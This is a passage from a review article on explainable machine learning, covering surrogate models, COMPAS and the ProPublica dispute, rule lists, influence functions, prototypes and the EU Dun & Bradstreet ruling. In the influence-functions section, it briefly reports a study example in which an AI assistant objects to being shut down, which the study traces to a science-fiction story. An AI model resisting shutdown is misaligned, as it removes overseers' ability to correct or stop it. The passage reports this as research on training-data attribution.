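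The penalty works at least partly by changing the model. Networks became closer to linear as the penalty increased. This fits the neighbourhood account, because neighbourhoods matter less when a model's slope is similar everywhere. But a standard penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement, so linearity does not fully explain the improvement. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all its inputs only if it is already simple. If they are right, training for agreement may help mainly where it produces a simpler model, and a bank could also choose a simple model directly.

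Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that better consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether people make better judgements with the new networks. The method also cannot determine which explanation of the original network was right, because it replaces that network with another.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat agreement between explanation methods as evidence. They borrow the idea from the philosophy of science that a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. Since researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, Schuster and Boge argue that methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same prediction, and different explanations of clearly different predictions. Because all the methods may agree and still be wrong, they also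 require each method to first show that it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

These checks are sensible, but they depend on the methods being independent and sharing a goal. Han and colleagues' results cast doubt on both conditions. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input agree partly because they are nearly the same calculation, so their agreement adds little evidence. LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on copies of the input with features missing, and unrealistic copies could mislead both methods. Schuster and Boge suggest that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps could support one another, but in the credit-score example two correct methods would disagree and so fail the test. One could answer that those two methods have different goals, but then "explain this prediction" is too vague a goal for the test, and someone has to specify the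 question before agreement can count as evidence. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well passing their tests predicts a correct explanation.

### Which features guarantee the decision?

In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, proposed rule-based explanations called "anchors". An anchor is a rule that almost always fixes a model's prediction, whatever the other features are. Its precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fit the rule. For our refused applicant, "no steady income" has a precision of 1, because everyone without a steady income is refused, and a coverage of 0.5, because half of all applicants lack one.

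The anchors method estimates precision by sampling, but the computer scientist João Marques-Silva and colleagues want a proof. They use automated reasoning to find a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the other features, and that would lose this guarantee if any feature were dropped. The loan example has only eight possible inputs, so we can check by hand that "no steady income" is the only such set for our applicant. Her savings and her lack of a guarantor are irrelevant to the refusal in this sense, yet SHAP gives them scores of +0.083 and −0.042. Marques-Silva and colleagues consider such scores a serious flaw because a user may think that an irrelevant feature influenced the decision.

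Defenders of SHAP can reply that the two approaches answer different questions, since SHAP measures how each fact shifts the expected output, while the logical approach identifies which facts settle the decision. In Shapley's formula, this difference is a change to the value function, and the averaging stays the same. If v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the refusal and 0 otherwise, income gets a score of 1 and the other two features get 0.

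The reply helps only users who know what a score measures, but the interviewees in the disagreement study tended to read explanations as lists of what mattered most for a prediction. Software rarely helps users compare the two kinds of explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) notes that well-known tools for exploring models do not support analysing rules and feature scores from the same model together, and recommends treating disagreements as a source of insight into the model.

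A decision can also have more than one logical explanation. An applicant with no steady income, savings or guarantor has two minimal reasons for her refusal: "no steady income", and "no savings and no guarantor". Each guarantees refusal, so a bank could truthfully give her either, but neither alone would tell her everything she needs to change. Proofs are also much harder to obtain for a large neural network than for a short lending rule, and they require access to the model's internals, which LIME and Kernel SHAP do not.

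## COMPAS and the choice between imitating an opaque model and replacing it

Some companies keep their models' internals secret, so outsiders cannot produce such proofs. The best-known secret model is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which featured in the disagreement study and which US courts and prisons use to predict reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), collects answers to 137 questions from defendants and criminal records, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant got into fights at school. The software uses some of the answers to calculate risk scores from 1 to 10, but the company does not publish the calculation.

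COMPAS scores can affect prison sentences. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores overturned a plea deal and gave him two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended one year in jail. The judge later reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

Zilly's case appears in *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica. Reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at similar rates overall, but in different ways.

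| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* also describes a regression that estimated the chance of a medium or high score from a defendant's race, age, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later offending. With the other factors equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

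That percentage applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and does not reoffend. His chance of a higher score, calculated from the published coefficients, was about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black. For a man under 25 with three earlier offences, the chances were about 64% and 74%, a relative difference of only 16%.

### How a global surrogate works

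ProPublica's regression resembles a global surrogate, which imitates a black box everywhere. The usual procedure for building one is as follows:

1. Collect many inputs, such as past loan applications.
2. Run the black box on each one and record its answer.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules, to those answers. What happened in the world, such as who repaid, plays no part.
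4. On inputs kept aside for testing, measure how often the two models agree.

The last step gives the surrogate's fidelity:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the black box, g is the surrogate, n is the number of test inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 when f and g agree and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a surrogate that copied a bad model exactly, including its mistakes, would have perfect fidelity.

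The false rule that helped our applicant, "approve if income is steady", is a surrogate for the lending model. It matches the model's decision on seven of the eight possible forms, so its fidelity is 87.5%. It fails only for applicants with a steady income but neither savings nor a guarantor, so its fidelity in practice depends on how common those applicants are. If 30% of real applicants were like this, fidelity would be 70%, even though the rule and the model were the same.

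The bank can at least detect this error, because it has both answers for every form. A surrogate that gives the same answers as the model but uses different inputs is harder to detect. Suppose again that everyone with a steady income, and nobody else, receives a monthly payslip. The rule "approve anyone who has a payslip and either savings or a guarantor" then matches the bank's model for every real applicant, even though the model ignores payslips. The bank could expose the mistake by submitting an invented form with an income and no payslip, but people who study COMPAS from outside cannot run such a test.

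### Did the regression show that COMPAS used race?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) accuses ProPublica of a mistake of this kind. She says the reporters fitted their own model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not.

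In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) looked at the lowest raw score anyone received at each age. If COMPAS worked as its user guide described, these scores should have formed a straight line. Instead, the general risk score appeared to fall by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

They then subtracted this estimated effect of age and used several machine-learning methods to predict what was left, with and without race. For the most accurate method, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. The improvement is small, but adding race improved the predictions in all eight comparisons they report. The data also lacked the answers about education, work and drug use, and the researchers acknowledge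 that only the company could verify their reconstruction.

Their criticism of ProPublica was inaccurate on one point. The 2018 version says the reporters assumed that scores changed linearly with age, but the published regression puts people into three age bands. The journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), says only that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The revised criticism still matters because the regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race. It puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same band, and Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33.

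ProPublica had already defended the regression against similar criticism from the company. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the reporters were looking for a relationship between race and high scores, with other factors held equal. On this reading, they were measuring a disparity and made no claim about the formula. *Machine Bias* says that the questionnaire does not ask about race, but it also says that the test "isolated the effect of race", which a regression with so many missing inputs cannot do.

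The difference in error rates does not depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues reply that age can also produce such a difference. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, compared with about 21 points for COMPAS. They add that a simple model using age and earlier offences had a gap as large as that of COMPAS. These two factors may account for the disparity, but a court still has to decide whether the disparity is acceptable.

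### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* makes a general case for building interpretable models from the start when decisions are high-stakes. She argues, as Afroogh and colleagues later did, that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and someone who cannot tell which ones should not trust it or the model.

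A perfect copy of a model makes the original unnecessary, but finding one can be useful. If a bank extracted the one-sentence lending rule from a neural network and checked it on all eight forms, it would no longer need the network, but it would know this only because it had tried to explain the network.

An explanation can also be true without reproducing the whole model. "Nobody without a steady income gets a loan" is correct for every applicant it covers, although it leaves out savings and guarantors and could not replace the model. Rudin accepts such incomplete explanations when they come from an interpretable model. In one of her examples, a lender has hundreds of conditions, each sufficient for refusal, and shows a rejected client only the one that applied to that client. A summary therefore only has to be right about the cases it claims to cover, and somebody has to be able to check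 that it is. Checking is easy with a readable model, but with a large black box it may take a difficult proof or a great deal of testing.

The usefulness of explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time depends largely on whether anyone can tell where the errors are. The lending surrogate matches the model on all four applicants it would refuse and on three of the four it would approve. A bank that knew this could safely use the surrogate to describe refusals of people without an income, but it could not learn this from the average fidelity of 87.5%.

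The purpose of an explanation also matters. A developer can test a doubtful explanation, whereas a defendant is subject to the decision. Rudin is sceptical even about developers, because they would have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. But she also describes a neural network for chest X-rays that was using the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment, and writes that even an explained black box would have revealed the problem.

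Her proposal to call many of these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations is easier to accept. ProPublica's regression would have caused less confusion under such a name.

COMPAS is an awkward example for an argument about machine learning. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely secret, and she places COMPAS in the second group. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company released the formula. The case is a strong argument for publishing such formulas, but it provides little evidence about whether a surrogate can usefully describe a neural network that its owner can inspect and run.

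### The accuracy of readable models

Replacing a black box makes sense only if the replacement predicts well enough. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart of its assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data, and she calls the trade-off a myth when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as age or income.

Her main example is a rule list from CORELS, an algorithm that she helped to develop:

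- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS finds the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Older methods for building trees and rule lists choose one condition at a time and may miss the best combination. If their output predicts badly, nobody can tell whether short lists can't predict well or the search missed a better one. CORELS proves that no other list scores better on error and length combined, and it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

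*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS on ten test samples. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points from sample to sample, so the half-point difference does not show that either is more accurate.

Matching COMPAS is not a high standard, however. About 55% of the defendants in ProPublica's data on reoffending within two years did not reoffend, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reports an important error in that data. Since both tools were tested on the same data, the finding that they are equally accurate is probably more reliable than either accuracy figure.

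In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that here too, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes. Her team won a prize with an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can inspect the features one at a time.

Readable models can also become more accurate because people can criticise them. In the August 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin describes her early work on New York's power grid, where a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could find faults in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of any of the black boxes. According to her earlier paper, the algorithms had differed by at most 1% on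 a fixed dataset, so comparing them only on finished data would have missed most of the benefit.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and the COMPAS and FICO comparisons predate today's models pretrained for tabular data, which a lender would now need to include. Rudin said in the 2026 interview that the point is still obvious from the standard benchmark datasets, at least for noisy problems such as loans and criminal risk.

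### Many models that are equally good

Her explanation for these results starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

{ f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A model may be worse than the best one by at most ε, a small amount such as one percentage point.

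Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that are about equally good. Two defendants with the same age and record may behave differently after release, and a formula that uses only age and record cannot then predict both correctly. This makes it hard to tell a slightly better model from a slightly worse one when data are limited. Rudin argues that if many different models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple.

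The 2018 paper conjectured that a large set "probably contains" simple models. By August 2026 she reported several proofs, by her and her collaborators, that noise allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions. A bank still has to find out how noisy its data are and then find a good simple model.

Equally accurate models can make different decisions. Two models that are each wrong about 34% of defendants could disagree about as many as 68% of them. Replacing COMPAS with an equally accurate rule list would therefore change many defendants' risk labels. People who received a high COMPAS score in the past would still need the old formula, or an explanation of it, to learn why.

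Several surrogates can also fit the same model about equally well, so the reasoning a person attributes to the model depends partly on which surrogate they use. Rudin and colleagues describe a separate study that considered all the models that closely imitate COMPAS and found which of them depend most and least on race. That study supports their criticism of ProPublica better than the age analysis does.

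Newer software makes that choice visible. Slides from a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD present TreeFARMS and TimberTrek as tools for getting all the good models instead of one and letting people explore them. A court could use such tools to look for a model with smaller racial disparities, but a company could just as easily use them to pick the model whose explanations look best.

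### Secrecy, cost and whether people understand the replacement

Rudin concedes that companies have a financial reason to prefer black boxes, since few customers would pay for a rule that fits on a card. She suggests a law banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well, and paying lump sums to people who develop the public alternatives. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The ban would need an agreed measure of performance, because a seller could otherwise choose one that favoured its own product. The reporting rule would at least let buyers see how much accuracy, if any, they gain from a black box.

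Northpointe told Rudin and her co-authors that every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables and scoring. They replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the person being scored does not have that access. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not have the formula. With a published scoring rule, he could have recalculated the score himself.

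More inputs also create more chances for a data-entry error. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of at least one error. Rudin uses a similar calculation against COMPAS, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one error is about 23% for 26 entries and about 3% for the three inputs of the CORELS list. Even a very simple scoring system can be given wrong data. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into one, and the man killed a bystander after his release.

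Interpretable models can also take a lot of effort to build. They require specialists who know the subject, and finding the best short model can be computationally hard. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before her group's software helped him. She argues that in high-stakes work a flawed model would be worse than this extra effort. Her argument is plausible for a court system that will use one model for years, but less so for a small organisation with no analysts.

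It is less certain that people understand the models that researchers call interpretable. Rudin says the term can have no single definition, but she defines it by a model's form, which must be useful to someone or follow known facts about the domain. A three-line rule list and a tree with 200 conditions are both logical models, but only the rule list is easy to remember. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the workings of even very small models were worse at noticing the models' large mistakes.

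Still, people can object to a model they can read. Anyone can see that the CORELS list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and a defence lawyer could challenge that in court. A judge could also see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know this. Rudin and colleagues present the list as a model that people can criticise, and do not recommend using it.

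Short rules over pixels would mean little to anyone, so for images Rudin's group builds networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, and reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. In the 2026 interview she accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a medical scan. She offers no replacement for large language models, and told AIhub that researchers have "no idea" how to make them interpretable because they do not yet know what interpretability would mean for such a model.

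## Influence functions and prototypes, which explain by examples

Rudin's image networks offer one kind of example-based explanation. Another kind points to examples in a model's training data, and researchers have applied it even to large language models. Some taxonomies also classify counterfactual explanations as example-based.

### How an influence function works

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training example had counted for slightly less. Removing each example in turn and training again would take far too long. They instead used a method from statistics that estimates the answer from the finished model:

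I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

- θ̂ stands for the model's fitted parameters, and the loss L measures how wrong the model is about a case.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) shows how hard the training example z pulls on the parameters. Examples that the model predicts badly tend to pull hardest.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement, which is larger where the other examples offer little resistance.
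- ∇L(z_test, θ̂) shows how that movement affects the loss on the case to be explained.

The result, I, is the rate at which the test loss changes as z gains weight. Removing z from the n training examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in loss is −I/n.

Suppose the bank's lending model had learned from past loans. It estimates the chance of repayment for anyone without a steady income as the repayment rate among ten such borrowers, two of whom repaid, and it refuses anyone whose estimate is below 0.5. Our applicant's estimate is 0.2. With squared error as the loss, the method predicts that removing one of the borrowers who repaid would lower her estimate by 0.8/10, to 0.12; the recalculated average is 1/9, or 0.11. Removing a defaulter would raise it by 0.2/10, to 0.22, which matches the recalculated average to two decimal places. Each repayer has four times as much influence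 as each defaulter because the model gives repayment a lower probability than default.

Koh and Liang tested the method on a fault they had planted. They took data on diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, and removed 20 children who had not returned to hospital within 30 days. Three of the remaining four had returned. A logistic regression trained on about 20,000 patients then made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause was not clear from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature that marked a patient as a child. But when they calculated influences on one wrong prediction, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This result is convincing for a simple model, where the mathematical assumptions hold.

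### Are the estimates right for deep networks?

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is usually untrue of neural networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation with retraining fell from 0.87 for a small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. Each figure comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images, so the general decline matters more than the exact values. Training settings also affected the correlation, which rose from 0.51 to 0.97 in a tiny network when training included a penalty on large weights.

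On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one test picture changed by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of a single training picture.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining. Retraining usually starts from scratch, whereas the formula describes a small change to the finished network. Researchers also add a term to the formula that keeps the parameters close to their current values. Finally, people often stop training early, so retraining can include the effect of training for longer. Errors in the calculation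 itself were much smaller for most networks. The paper concludes that the formula accurately estimates something different, roughly how the network would change if it stopped fitting one example while its other predictions stayed much the same.

That defends the calculation, but it does not answer Koh and Liang's original question. An applicant who asks whether the bank would have refused her without certain old loans wants to know what the model would have decided if it had been retrained without them.

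Influence functions are a form of data attribution, and later methods predict much more accurately how a model's outputs would change if some of its training data were removed. Researchers often judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score. They remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated influence exactly by working backwards through every step of a training run. They also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so that retrained models differed only in their training data. After removing 1% of the data, their method scored 0.96 on small photographs, against 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better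 than chance.

These results fit Bae and colleagues' diagnosis, because MAGIC follows the training that took place instead of assuming that it reached an optimum. However, each prediction takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the training procedure may need adjusting first. *TRAK* (2023), an older method, needs less compute but relies on several approximations. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), one of them causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones, while another can lose even that distinction if users cut compute too far.

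MAGIC's predictions also get worse as more data is removed, and the loan example shows why. The bank would have to drop six of the eight defaulters before the applicant's estimate reached 0.5. Adding up their six separate influences predicts an estimate of only 0.32, because each influence describes a small change to the full set of ten borrowers.

### Tracing what language models learned

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied a faster approximation of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction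 story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. They concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that role-playing of this kind comes more from imitation than from sophisticated planning.

They also found that influence was spread over many passages, and that it almost disappeared when key phrases appeared in the reverse order. But they could search only a fraction of the training data, and they checked their estimates against the answer to Bae and colleagues' modified question instead of retraining the model. The Hal passage is a very plausible source, which is a reason to test its influence in a way that doesn't depend on how well it seems to fit.

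In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed such a test. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They selected questions that only the model with the full data got right, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact.

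| What the model had to learn | Share of the top ten that contained it, at best |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, or words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

For reflexives, a standard keyword search found relevant sentences every time. A sentence without a reflexive may still be relevant, though, since "the boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn to write "himself". Facts are even harder to trace. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models had often learned the answer some other way.

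*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests like this, which look for known supporting examples, from tests that predict the output of retrained models. A method could do well on one and badly on the other. Recent studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Data attribution accounts for only 2% of the conference papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' count, which is little effort for such a difficult problem.

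### "This looks like that"

Explaining by prototypes does not require anyone to reconstruct a training run. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained ProtoPNet to identify 200 species of bird. The network converts a picture into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It has ten prototypes for every species, each taken from a patch of a real training picture. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch in the new picture and turns the distance d into a similarity score:

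similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The network multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. In one picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for that species' head scored 3.954, while the best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. If we ignore ε, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

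The weighted sum produces the model's prediction, so it cannot differ from the model as a surrogate can. But the distances depend on the lists of numbers that an ordinary neural network produces. A person can see that the network matched two patches without knowing whether it matched them by colour, shape or something people would not notice.

*HIVE* (2021) compared the networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, two rank correlations, −0.25 and −0.52, were not statistically significant, but the reported p-values imply only about ten data points for each, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected. The ProtoTree result is more worrying, because a user who sees no resemblance between two patches has little reason to accept "this looks like that" as an explanation.

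One response, in *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), is to illustrate each prototype with several patches. This makes it easier to guess what the patches have in common, such as a shade of blue, though people could still guess wrongly. Accuracy remained comparable on standard tests.

Prototypes can also summarise a whole dataset. MMD-critic chooses a few cases whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) sets out, it minimises

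(average similarity among prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between prototypes and data) + (average similarity within the data)

The first term discourages near-duplicates, and the second rewards prototypes that resemble many cases. MMD-critic pairs the prototypes with "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent poorly. For the bank's refusals, a prototype would be someone without a steady income, and a criticism might be someone with a steady income but neither savings nor a guarantor. Seeing both would stop a loan officer from concluding that a steady income is enough to get a loan.

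### History, resemblance and input

Our applicant could receive three quite different accounts of her refusal:

| Explanation | What the bank might tell her | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Most earlier borrowers without a steady income defaulted, which lowered her estimate | Retrain without some of them |
| Prototype | Her form closely resembles that of a typical refused applicant | Recalculate the similarity |
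| Feature attribution | Her lack of a steady income contributed −0.417 to the output (SHAP) | Recalculate with the same value function |

Influence functions explain a prediction by the model's training data, prototypes by the input's resemblance to a typical case, and feature attribution by the input's own features. All three explanations can be true at once, and they give a loan applicant different grounds for complaint. She might object that ten old loans are too few to learn from, that she is unlike the typical case, or that the bank recorded her income wrongly.

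The training examples that most influenced a prediction can be very different from those that most resemble the input. When Koh and Liang examined a network that had correctly recognised a fish, some of the most helpful training pictures showed dogs. Even the network's internal representations of these pictures were very different from that of the fish, but the pictures had helped it learn the boundary between the two classes.

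Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found a similar split across 12 methods and seven language models. They used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. It never exceeded 65% when one method used gradients to estimate the effect of training and the other compared the meaning of texts.

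A single scale of faithfulness would therefore penalise some methods for failing to do things they were not designed to do. Retraining without a prototype's source picture tests that picture's influence, and the network might choose a similar patch from another picture. Changing an applicant's income on the form tests a feature score but not the influence of old loans. Researchers can still compare all three methods by how well they help people with the same task.

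### Do people do better with examples?

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples supported people's decisions better than feature-based explanations did. Yet 11 participants preferred features and 10 preferred examples, and seven of the 11 who preferred features had performed better with examples. Examples encouraged more independent reasoning, but features were easier to take in and required less time and effort. The split in preferences is uncertain because so few people took part.

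*LEAFAGE* (2018) reports a user study in which people rated examples as more helpful for decisions than feature importance. Adding feature importance to the examples did not significantly raise their rating. On a test of how well they understood the model, people did worse with feature importance than with no explanation, although the researchers wanted a more comprehensive test.

The design of an explanation may matter as much as whether it uses examples or features. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022), people estimated the similarity score a black-box model would give two sentences. They did significantly better with analogies (other pairs of sentences with the model's scores) than with a simpler example-based method. A full feature-based explanation, which included interactions between words, also beat the simpler method.

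The reader's experience may matter too. The survey by Rong and colleagues lists one study in which examples improved the joint performance of experts and AI, while features improved that of novices and AI. In another study it lists, examples made no significant difference. An experienced loan officer may learn more from a past case because she already knows which details to compare, while a new colleague may need feature scores to find them.

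## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet ruling and counterfactual explanations

A loan officer can often choose which explanation to look at, while a refused applicant usually has to take what the company sends her, unless the law gives her a right to more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that right includes.

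An Austrian operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. CK wanted to know how the check had worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 the court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but refused to act, accepting that the company had met its obligations although it had disclosed nothing further. CK challenged that refusal in court.

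There were also signs that the company's information was false. The score it disclosed to CK showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed at least the data used about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

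### What the court required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism worked and of its result. Even if its model is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

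According to the court, a company does not meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation. Most people could not follow either one. A company could therefore disclose the formula, a closely guarded secret that was on the expert's list, and still not have explained the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. It also told Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had reported to her.

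In the loan example, the bank's one-sentence lending rule would probably satisfy the court, but a printout of a neural network's weights would not. "We refused you because you have no guarantor" is concise and clear, but it is not the rule the bank applied. The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable, but it does not require that CK be able to check the explanation herself. For errors in her personal data, the court refers her to a separate right to see those data.

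If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case weighing. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025), so it left CK's dispute to the Vienna court.

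### The argument over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people the right to meaningful information. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in Recital 71, which is part of the law's non-binding introduction.

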